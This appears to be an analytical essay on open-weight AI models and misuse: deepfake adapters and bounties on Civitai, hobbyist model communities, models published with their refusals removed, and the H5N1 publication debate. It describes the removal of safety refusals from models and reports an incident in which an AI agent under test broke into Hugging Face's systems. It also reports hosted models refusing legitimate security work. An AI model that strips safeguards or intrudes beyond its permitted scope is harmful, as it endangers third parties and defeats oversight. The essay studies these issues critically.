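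Input moderation helps a business keep a chatbot built on Mistral's models from producing abuse. But someone who downloads the weights can leave the moderation out, as Stable Diffusion's users did with its classifier. Mistral's published safeguard therefore addressed its customers' main worry better than the risk of open weights. Larger companies did not always disclose more. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta had a safety framework but released its most advanced open-weight series without a public assessment against that framework.

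### The study of video models

By 2025, video generators were reaching the quality that image generators had reached in 2022. To find out which open models people used for sexual videos, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They found ten families, each including a developer's original model and everything others have made from it.

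They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups to see where they could count search results. They could do so on Civitai, an archive of Civitai material and six Reddit forums. For each family, they calculated its share of the results for ordinary content and its share for NSFW ("not safe for work") content, which is mostly nudity and sex. The ratio of the second share to the first is above 1 when the family is more prominent in NSFW content than in ordinary content.

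Two model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for about 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums and 40% on the ordinary ones. Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive and 41% of the others, as well as 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai.

There is strong evidence that a few models dominate, but weaker evidence that they are disproportionately used for sexual content. Wan made up 91% of the ordinary videos on Civitai too, so its ratio there was only 1.04, and its dominance mostly reflects its general popularity. Kamachee and colleagues also name Tencent's HunyuanVideo and a model called LTX-Video as disproportionate, but each had a ratio above 1 on only one of the three measures. LTX-Video's ratio was 2.33 for models on Civitai and 0.04 on Reddit.

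None of these counts measures abuse directly. The study assumes that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for non-consensual content. That is plausible, since the same capabilities can produce both, but the counts don't distinguish a video of an invented adult from one of a real classmate. They also leave out videos that people make but never post.

The team also read the technical reports for all ten families. None described a staged release or tests of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. Five of the families had licences that prohibited non-consensual sexual imagery. Nvidia reported testing its Cosmos model for sexual content, while Genmo, a startup, reported no safeguards for its Mochi 1. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

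### Would cleaner training data have helped?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who publish realistic video models without filtering the training data or adding durable safeguards contribute to harm they could foresee and reduce. Their main evidence is the history of Stable Diffusion. They counted the results for three sexual search terms on Civitai, and the fine-tuned models tagged NSFW.

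| Version | Training data | Sexual images found | NSFW models | NSFW models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Barely filtered | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | Filtered for adult content | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| XL (2023) | Not described in its technical report | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The last column shows that much of the drop for version 2 happened because people had largely stopped building on it for any purpose. The ratios imply that version 2 had only about 930 non-sexual models, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1. Sexual models became about 200 times rarer and the rest about 80 times rarer. The sexual share of models therefore fell from about a third to a sixth, a worthwhile reduction but much smaller than the raw counts suggest.

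The filter may have caused the wider decline too, since some users said they abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images. The new text encoder and the poor pictures of people probably also contributed, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may matter. They infer from the later rise that Stability AI went back to training on sexual content for the XL version. But the company says it filters the versions it alone developed, which should include XL, so either the inference is wrong or the filter let through a lot of sexual content.

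The video results do not show a simple benefit from filtering either. Alibaba reported, in a single sentence without details, that it had filtered all of Wan's training data for sexual content, yet Wan became the favourite. Genmo reported no filtering for Mochi 1, which had ratios of only 0.05. A model's quality and the number of people already making tools for it may affect its misuse more than its developer's stated precautions.

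A startup could make a strong case against filtering its training data. Users would switch to an older or rival model, so the startup would lose business without helping victims. If they stayed, one skilled person could fine-tune the model to restore what was filtered out and share the adapter, as thousands have done on Civitai. Filtering would also remove harmless pictures of people. François and colleagues note growing support for the view that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model, which would make apps and hosts responsible for more of the safety work.

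Kamachee and colleagues reply that safeguards can reduce harm even if they don't stop everyone, particularly because many of the people making these images are teenagers with little skill. They compare the problem to online piracy, citing one study in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find copies. They also point to newer methods for removing abilities from a trained model, one of which withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images.

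The piracy comparison is better evidence for moderation by hosts than for filtering by developers, because search engines made pirated films harder to find without changing the films. Filtering a model has the same weakness as the face-swapping project's proposed filter, because it helps little if adapters that undo it are easy to find.

Filtering training data should help most when no comparable unfiltered model is public. This was the case when Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but they didn't filter the data until three months later, when users already had an alternative. If they had filtered it before the first release, groups like Unstable Diffusion would probably still have trained a sexual version, but they would have needed data, money and time. For a startup releasing a model when many similar ones are already public, filtering has less benefit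 and a greater risk of losing users.

### Training on other people's computers

Some startups, including Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models across computers that belong to many different people. In one common method, every participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it on part of the data. After a while each participant sends back the changes to the weights, and the system averages them. If participant i's change is Δᵢ and there are n participants, the new weights are roughly

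W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Participants then continue from the new weights. Because they exchange changes only occasionally, ordinary internet connections can be fast enough.

The startup usually chooses the data and the design and publishes the result, while contributors decide whether to lend their machines. But in this method every contributor also has the weights and could publish them, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With hundreds of contributors, the startup can't count on all of them to keep a model private. It could split the model's layers across machines before training begins, so that no contributor has a complete copy.

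## Image-model creators on Civitai

After Stable Diffusion's release, hobbyists began making adapters that taught it new styles, objects and faces. Many share their work on Civitai, an American website that opened in November 2022. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users two years later. The site gives hobbyists an audience and rewards popular work, but unlike startups, they have no investors to impress.

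### Making and publishing an adapter

A creator starts with an idea, such as a 1980s fashion look or an animal character, and gathers pictures of it. They discard the poor ones, label the rest, choose a base model and train an adapter on a home or rented computer. A few dozen pictures are often enough. They then generate test images, adjust the training and try again. To publish the adapter, they upload the file to a page with a name, tags, a description and sample images.

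Adapters can fill gaps in a base model. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) spoke to a creator who had prompted Stable Diffusion XL for a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress. The model produced a Japanese kimono or something unrelated, so he collected pictures of hanbok, tagged them by hand and trained an adapter on them.

The same process works with photographs of a particular woman. The first adapter of a woman who isn't famous has a high marginal risk because it lets strangers make pictures of her that no base model could produce.

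### What Civitai rewards

Civitai has its own currency, Buzz, which it has sold at 1,000 to the dollar. Users spend it on the site's image generator and can tip creators with it. In late 2023 Civitai added bounties, in which a user describes an adapter or image and offers Buzz to whoever makes it best. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) also describes a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and argues that it encouraged people to make such models.

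Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 61% asked for adapters, which the winner could share for others to reuse. By September 2024, more than half of each week's new bounties involved nudity, sex or other mature content. About 7% of all bounties (323) requested images or models of real people, and 290 of these were for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly for mature content, but people could also use adapters made for the other requests to produce it.

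Most of these requests were for actors and other public figures. *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*, a 404 Media report, found at least one for a private person with no significant public presence. In four of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the requester claimed to want pictures of themselves or their wife, but nobody could verify this.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per model. Bounties and private commissions would add to this, but most creators probably made these models for attention or their own use more than for money.

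### What 19 creators thought of the rules

Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 US-based creators for 75 to 90 minutes each. Seventeen made models as a hobby, and two were freelancers who took commissions. Eleven published on Civitai, and the rest used Hugging Face, GitHub or Discord groups. The researchers showed them a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules and asked how they would follow it.

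All 19 recognised that models for making sexual images of children, or realistic images of identifiable people, can cause further harm once they are public. Twelve wanted platforms to ban such models firmly. Some of them thought strict rules would also help creators by drawing a broader audience to the site.

Seven interviewees had doubts about strict rules, mainly because they could not vouch for the safety of their own models. Creators usually haven't seen all the pictures used to train their base model, and they can't predict what users will type or which other models users will merge with theirs. Several also found the guideline too vague to apply and wanted examples of acceptable training pictures.

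One man who makes models for soccer memes supported restrictions to protect minors and prevent hate speech, but he trained his models on pictures of real players, so a ban on models of real people would also cover his. His complaint about such a ban is fair, since a meme of a famous player in his kit is very different from a nude. It is still a difficult case for a host, because an adapter trained to make the memes may also be able to produce nudes.

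### Testing, responsibility and demand

Some creators tested a base model before building on it. One had come across harmful models while remixing other people's work, and worried that her own users would unexpectedly get harmful images. Another ran a set of prompts through several models and chose one that seemed safer. Creators also removed obviously illegal or explicit pictures from their training data, and tested words they thought a model should not respond to.

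These checks can reveal a problem, but passing them is weak evidence that a model is safe. If one prompt in 100 produces something harmful, a creator who tries 20 typical prompts will miss it about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The soccer creator said people tend to treat such work as time-consuming and optional, and no employer or host requires it.

Most interviewees who discussed responsibility divided it between creators before release and users afterward. They thought creators should choose training data carefully and document the model, and that users should answer for what they make with it. One interviewee had found pornographic images that people made with his model against his wishes.

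That division is reasonable for an adapter that draws hairstyles or superheroes, but much less so for an adapter of one woman's face, because its creator chose who the images would show and could have asked for her consent.

Demand also influenced what creators made. Several studied trends and popular models before choosing a concept. One said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences often want sexually or politically offensive images, so creators supply them to get attention. Interviewees complained that the anime pictures people train models on exaggerate women's bodies, and two wanted platforms to make creators deal with such problems.

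### Attribution tools and private groups

The researchers showed the creators designs for two tools: a form for disclosing a model's sources and safety tests, and a mark on each generated image that viewers could click to learn which model had made it. The creators mostly valued the tools as protection for themselves, although such tools are supposed to tell the public where a model or image comes from. They hoped to get credit, set limits on use and defend their reputations if somebody misused a model. Some also wanted to block users who made unethical images.

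Some also saw the mark as free advertising, like a logo. Others feared that it would spoil the picture or reveal private information about them. Kang and colleagues warn that creators who use disclosure to build a brand may exaggerate or omit what they took from others. Nine interviewees worried about other creators copying their models, yet creators in the study often trained on artists' pictures without confirming the licences. They tended to regard this as fair use.

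Seventeen of the 19 relied heavily on other creators for help, 14 of them mainly through Discord. Friends there found errors, recommended base models and commented on early versions. One man who makes models of hairstyles asked his group whether his images were religiously appropriate, for example for Muslim women, before he promoted the model. This kind of review is useful and happens before release, when the creator can still change or withhold the model.

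Six creators shared their models only in private channels with people they trusted, in effect a restricted release that no policy required. They wanted to avoid copying, and they felt less need to write disclaimers for people they knew. Another creator published on Civitai but felt uneasy because the site had so much sexual content. He feared people would ask questions about his adapter, even though it was harmless.

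The private groups' rules mostly protected their members. Anyone who copied someone's model or failed to give credit could lose their membership, which serious creators wanted to avoid. Groups were less strict about models for explicit images unless they harmed a member. The women whose faces appear in such images usually aren't members, so these rules do little to protect them.

### How far to trust the interviews

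People discussing ethics with a researcher tend to give answers that make them look responsible. Kang and colleagues noticed signs of this in their pilot interviews. In the main study, they first described common public worries about open models, then asked creators whether anything similar had come up in their own work. This makes problems easier to admit but can't remove the bias. As with the face-swapping project, people who make abusive images also had little reason to volunteer. The interviews are better evidence of which norms creators know about than of how many creators follow them.

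### The Oxford count

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford used Civitai's data interface to list every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. The researchers call these deepfake variants, meaning versions of a model adapted to depict identifiable people. Four-fifths were tagged as LoRA adapters, and most had a real person's name in the title.

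The finding that 96% depicted women comes from a smaller sample, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in the larger set were also of women. To build the smaller sample, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models named after Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of open image models. They left out rarely used models and copies of the base models, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and judged about 2,080 to be deepfake variants.

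Civitai's rules at the time prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but this applied to the pictures on the site, such as a model's sample images. A creator could upload a model of an actress with non-sexual samples, and users could download it and make pornography of her. Hugging Face's written policy was broader, prohibiting content published without the consent of the people it represented, but the researchers still found almost 200 deepfake variants there.

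Few creators on Civitai stated a sexual purpose. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% or fewer had "nude" or "nsfw". These figures probably understate how many creators had sexual images in mind, since an explicit tag might have led Civitai to remove the model. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate images to test what the models produced, and they could not see how people used the models.

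The count omits models that creators tagged differently, shared privately or never published. It may also include some that don't depict a real person. Wagner and Cetinic used a different method and found a similar number. Of the 221,304 models and adapters they surveyed on Civitai, 33,804 (about 15%) were flagged as depicting a real person. The download total is harder to interpret, because one person may download hundreds of models, and each model can generate any number of images.

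Not all the subjects were celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Downloads were also spread widely, with the 100 most popular models accounting for under 10% of the total.

Only 2,804 accounts had published a celebrity model, and half of them had published just one. The other 1,407 accounts had uploaded 96% of the models, including 975 from a single account. So most creators on Civitai could disapprove of sexual deepfakes while the site filled up with models suited to making them. As in the unilateralist's curse, the majority's restraint does little if a minority can supply everyone. Because uploads are so concentrated, a host could remove much of the supply by closing a few hundred accounts, which is close to what Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

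Civitai enforced some rules more effectively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for generating child sexual abuse material, and the Oxford team found no model designed for photorealistic images of minors.

### Pressure from suppliers and payment companies

Civitai tightened its rules on real people several times, usually after outside pressure. In late 2023, on the day 404 Media published an investigation, the site began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML, which supplied Civitai's computing power, also took action. Both companies' measures covered only Civitai's own image generator. Civitai soon told its users that it had found a possible new supplier and that sexual image generation might return the next day.

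Civitai also put a notice on bounties requesting depictions of real people, saying only work-safe images were allowed. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the ordinary requests but on only 14 of the 24 mature ones (58%).

Payment companies had more influence. In spring 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai banned several categories of sexual content. It also stopped creators from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Civitai's card processor was not satisfied, and from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

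Justin Maier, Civitai's chief executive, told LA Weekly that the company's payment provider did not want to support sites that allow explicit AI content. He decided to look for a processor that specialises in high-risk businesses so that Civitai could keep that content. On 22 May, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model and image of a real person, including those that were not explicit. It said the removal was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week.

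The announcement also mentioned the Take It Down Act, which the US president had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. Both laws probably influenced the decision, but the payment companies set the deadline. They achieved in days what press coverage and earlier rules had not in 18 months, because Civitai could not easily sell Buzz without them. They also decided which content had to go, so Civitai kept legal pornography of invented people but removed the soccer memes. Civitai said it was working with partners on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models of real people to return.

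Creators had limited options for moving their banned models to Tensor.Art, Civitai's main rival. Tensor.Art also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

The developer of a base model can also put pressure on a host. On 31 July 2025 Stability AI began prohibiting sexually explicit uses of its models. Civitai told users in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in the site's generator.

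### Whether the models disappeared or moved

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban, according to 404 Media. The Oxford team had counted far fewer, but later uploads could explain much of the difference. Creators were uploading almost 2,400 celebrity models a month by December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the Oxford total to about 46,000.

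Civitai had given uploaders short notice before it removed their work, and users organised on Discord to save what they could. By July 2025 they had copied more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, so at least a tenth of those deleted were back online within two months. Users gave the copies generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them, and set up a separate index for finding them. The rest of the deleted models may survive on people's own computers.

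Some activity may also have moved to forums. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan threads where people make sexual images of real people without their consent. Mentions of adapters, models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the paper describes as possible displacement from Civitai. The evidence is weak because the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no earlier level for comparison. June also has only 22 days of data, so the monthly total would have risen in July even if the daily rate had stayed the same.

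The comments suggest that the ban moved some of the activity elsewhere and made adapters harder to find. One user wrote in July that people had to make new celebrity adapters privately because of Civitai's ban, and that he could not find any for two women he named. The guides members shared linked to 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities, far fewer than Civitai had hosted. Many of those guides were no longer accessible by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

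Forum members also taught new creators. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who started out in other roles and later began posting images they had made. Forty of them had previously interacted with members who offered guides or advice. The study doesn't compare them with users who never became creators, so it can't show that the advice made the difference. Kang and colleagues' interviewees received the same kind of help on Discord, but this forum's norms favoured abuse.

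Civitai's enforcement was incomplete. In January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that deepfakes of real people still appeared to be on the site. After the ban, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that people often use as code for abusive models, and found more than 29,000 results. Many of these words also have innocent meanings, so the count is an upper limit on the number of abusive models the search detected. It is also weak evidence of how many models depict real people.

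None of these studies counted new models of real people across all the sites before and after the ban, so they can't show whether people now make fewer. There is better evidence that ready-made ones became harder to find, which matters most for users who could download an adapter but would not train one. A determined creator can still train one with only some photographs and a base model.

Payment companies may also have lost some of their influence over Civitai. A competitor's marketing page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, says that Civitai split in April 2026 and moved its full catalogue and its community for mature content to a second site that accepts only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* for July 2026 also mention the second site. If Sogni is right, card companies can no longer threaten that site by refusing to process its payments.

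## Hobbyists who run and modify language models at home

Someone who has downloaded a language model can run it without a website, a subscription or an internet connection, so payment companies don't have the power over them that they had over Civitai, which needed its customers' money. Many people who run models this way meet on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's LLaMA models. They compare models, help one another run them and publish modified versions, so their discussions show what many users of small developers' models want.

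### How the r/LocalLLaMA study worked

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum. These date from 10 March 2023, soon after Meta released its first LLaMA model, to 30 January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best private ones.

A program sorted the posts into 56 topics by the similarity of their text. The researchers chose 23 topics relevant to their questions and drew their sample from the posts with the most comments. They dropped posts that dealt only with closed models, operating-system problems or particular hardware. This left 134 posts, about one in 400. One researcher labelled the comments by theme and discussed the labels with the rest of the team. The paper gives the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813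 comments in another, without explaining the difference.

Choosing busy threads favours subjects that people like to argue about. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the general public. The researchers asked what members mean by openness, why they adopt open models and how they solve problems together, but not how they decide whether a model is safe to release. This is the main limitation, because it makes the study only indirect evidence about safety norms.

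### What members valued

The largest theme, with 314 labels, was open source itself, including what the term means and how regulation might affect it. These are some of the others:

| Theme | Labels |
|---|---|
| Building tools and experimenting | 284 |
| Cost | 144 |
| Privacy | 129 |
| Censorship | 34 |
| Independence from companies | 28 |
| Reliability and transparency | 28 |
| Risk | 20 |

The counts depend on which threads the researchers picked, so small differences mean little. Still, members in this sample talked far more about making things than about avoiding refusals. One member used a model to read his news feeds each morning and sort the articles by his interests. Another worked with therapy patients and needed a model that kept their conversations private.

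One member complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their workflows. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. This permanence is one of the things these users like about open weights, but it also makes a harmful release impossible to recall.

Members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 on the cheapest hosted service. Another calculated that a new laptop would have to run a small model non-stop for six years to pay for itself. People who already owned the hardware could at least experiment without worrying about usage fees.

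Hobbyists who complained about refusals called commercial safety filters paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted models that would not refuse to write horror stories or engage in erotic role-play, among other things. Some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography, while a few worried that it could replace contact with people.

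### What members expected of one another

Lee and colleagues report that members saw little risk in letting people fine-tune models freely. Like the face-swapping volunteers, members argued that bad actors will exist whether or not the models do. But in the paper's count, 14 comments rated risk as high and 14 rated it as low. However, the one high-risk comment the paper quotes is about companies that sell artificial companions, so members may have worried about some uses of AI without objecting to open weights.

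Some also argued that restrictions would backfire. If Hugging Face and GitHub stopped hosting certain models, people would get them from anonymous file-sharing networks, where a download is more likely to contain malicious code. The added risk to people who would still download the models has to be weighed against the number who would give up, which the forum's members had no way to estimate.

Members held developers to standards, mostly about usefulness and honesty. They challenged benchmark results that looked cherry-picked and asked for missing code. One told a developer that software should collect data only from users who opt in. None of the study's categories for comments on projects concerned whether the developer should have released the work. This is weak evidence that members rarely raised the question, because the researchers designed the categories to study collaboration, but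 researchers also found that bias and moderation rarely came up in Hugging Face's discussion threads.

Forum members also encouraged each other to release more. The makers of a voice assistant and a phone app published their code after other members showed interest. When one member shared a fine-tuned model but could not afford to train larger versions, others donated computing power and trained it in several sizes, up to 30 billion weights. Strangers may turn a hobbyist's modest experiment into something much more capable, and it would be sensible to consider that before posting there.

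### Why some developers publish models without refusals

A minority of developers publish models specifically because the models don't refuse requests. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the refusals by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. More than half of the modified models identified in Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* were in a format meant for home computers.

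The developer Eric Hartford made an early case for models without built-in refusals in his essay *Uncensored Models*. At the time, many open chat models were trained on ChatGPT's answers and so picked up its refusals. Hartford thought those refusals reflected American law, American popular culture and progressive politics. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote. He accepted that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make bombs or drugs, and that refusals protect the company running it.

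The argument from culture supports having a variety of models with different limits. A religious group that dislikes ChatGPT's values probably wants a model with its own values, including some refusals. Hartford replied that such a group has to start from a model with no limits and add its own. That is a reason to give the unrestricted model to people who plan to build on it, but a public download also gives it to anyone who wants to use it unchanged. Hartford also tried to remove "biased" answers along with refusals, and a reader of the essay asked how he could do so without adding a bias of his own.

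Hartford also argued from ownership. His toaster toasts when he wants, and he thought a model on his own computer should likewise answer when he asks. This argument is persuasive for running a model at home but weaker for publishing one, because an uploaded model runs on thousands of computers that belong to other people. Hartford could answer that those people have the same rights over their machines as he does, and that most of them can't modify a model themselves. Ownership alone can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is whether their freedom outweighs the harm that a few of them might do.

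Fiction is the easiest reason to accept for loosening a model's refusals. A novelist may need convincing dialogue for a murderer, and a model that refuses to write the scene is no use. But a model could write violent scenes and still refuse to give working instructions for a weapon, so the needs of novelists do not by themselves justify removing every refusal. Hartford offered curiosity as a reason, arguing that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one, but the publisher of a model cannot tell which a user has in mind.

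Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes software for removing refusals, gave WYSU a more political reason. He objected that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, which he said creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also feared that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. His worry has some basis, since large AI companies use less restricted versions of their own models. However, removing the refusals from an open model doesn't give the public the companies' best models or the computing power to run thousands of copies at once.

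People outside the hobby also see uses for these models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU that the models help with security research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, said police could use them to simulate attacks. Both also warned about the models' dangers.

### What the publisher cannot control

Hartford ended his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with the models, as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. But a shopkeeper can refuse to sell a knife to a customer who says he plans to hurt someone, while a developer who uploads a model for anyone to download never meets its users and can't see what they ask it to do.

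WYSU found anecdotes of misuse but could not reliably establish its overall extent, because the models run on private computers. In a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State, someone claimed to have used such a model to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, when a user wanted help with scam calls, someone recommended software that stops models from refusing requests. Neither case shows that a model made a crime possible.

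Weidmann compared AI models to search engines, which criminals also use. On that view, a model adds little risk whenever the information is already online. Hunter worried mainly that models without refusals, unlike a list of search results, can encourage someone who describes a plan for violence. He had seen them do so cheerfully. An isolated person might be more affected by the encouragement than by the information.

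Applications built on these models are better evidence of intent than the models themselves. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found models without refusals in 52 web services and 229 applications on GitHub, and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Some of the services wrote malicious code, and some produced sexual content about children. The operators used at least a quarter of the models behind the web services in ways the models' licences prohibited.

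The study's larger numbers depend on broad definitions. It counted 11,598 models as uncensored, but these included base models that nobody had trained to refuse, one of them with 19 million downloads. It also counted all sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, although such writing about adults is legal in many countries and hobbyists openly defend it.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,643 applications, labeling a quarter explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. Nobody checked the labels, so the exact share is uncertain. Even a much smaller share would mean dozens of programs built for fraud, hacking or similar purposes. Their developers would have had more work if they had needed to remove the models' refusals themselves, though how much more depends on how easy removal has become.

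The risk also grows as models improve. WYSU cites an international scientific report that put open-weight models less than a year behind the best private ones. Removing a model's refusals gives it no new knowledge, so a weak model without refusals may do little damage, but the same change is far more serious in a model that can find and exploit software flaws. A hobbyist who published a model without refusals in 2023 and caused no harm therefore can't assume that doing the same with a newer model would be harmless. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as in the Deep Ignorance project, would leave the model with less dangerous knowledge to reveal if a user removed its refusals.

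### Why removing the first upload is not enough

The publisher or Hugging Face can delete a model, but by then other people have often copied it. 10a Labs found that others repackaged each original no-refusal model an average of 2.4 times, so a copy usually remains available after the first upload is gone. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to at least one of five other hosts, where Hugging Face can't remove them.

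### When Hugging Face needed an open-weight model

In July 2026 commercial AI services blocked legitimate requests from Hugging Face's security staff, a problem that hobbyists also complain about. The staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading models through these services. Their requests had to include real attack commands, and the services' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

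Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. With AI, they did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data, and the passwords and access keys it referred to, inside Hugging Face. The company advised other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. It said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

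Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, but the account of the blocked requests is specific enough to take seriously. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

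The day after Forlini's article, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion while it was testing them with reduced refusals on hacking. Refusals had also obstructed the defenders, so the case is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for publishing models with their refusals removed, because GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release from a large developer and Hugging Face mentions no changes to it.

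Hosted services could also make exceptions for vetted users, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack through a programme for security teams. Organisations that apply in time can avoid refusals this way, but they still have to send sensitive data to another company. A small organisation may have neither the approval nor the hardware when an attack begins. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller open model would be good enough in that situation. Another replied that four desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 itself, a setup that a small company could afford but that is expensive for most hobbyists.

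## Publication and self-regulation in biology

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it cited biotechnology as a field with long experience of risky publications. Biologists call research "dual use" if people could use its results for harm as well as good. They have tried withholding details, pausing experiments, writing codes of conduct and checking who buys their materials. Each measure worked on some people but not others, depending mostly on what they needed from someone else.

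### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his group's paper to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to Nature. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but publishing the details might also have helped someone start a pandemic.

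The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies. In December 2011 its advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), asked the journals to leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. According to *The NSABB Recommendations*, the board had heard from experts on influenza and public health and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits. The request was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

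The board wanted the missing details to be available to scientists and officials with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised publishing both papers in full. According to Patexia's *Research on altered H5N1 virus uncensored*, one of its arguments was that censorship would make countries such as Indonesia less willing to share virus samples with foreign researchers.

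The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority thought the new versions would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for them. Kawaoka believed he had persuaded members by explaining the value of his work for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to NIH that the meeting had been more about escaping a difficult situation than about weighing the risks.

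The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### Who could have stopped them

The board could only advise the director of NIH and the health secretary, who also had little power over the manuscripts. NIH could have threatened the researchers' future grants, but it had already paid for the experiments. The journals could refuse to print the papers, and they voluntarily delayed publication.

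The Dutch government had binding power under trade law. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to a US journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court later ruled that he had needed it, but an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed the licence.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they later extended to about a year. No law required the pause, but only a few laboratories could do the work. Their leaders knew one another and depended on the same funders, so anyone who broke the pause would have been easy to identify. These conditions are close to ideal for avoiding the unilateralist's curse, but they don't exist among the hundreds of thousands of people who upload models to Hugging Face.

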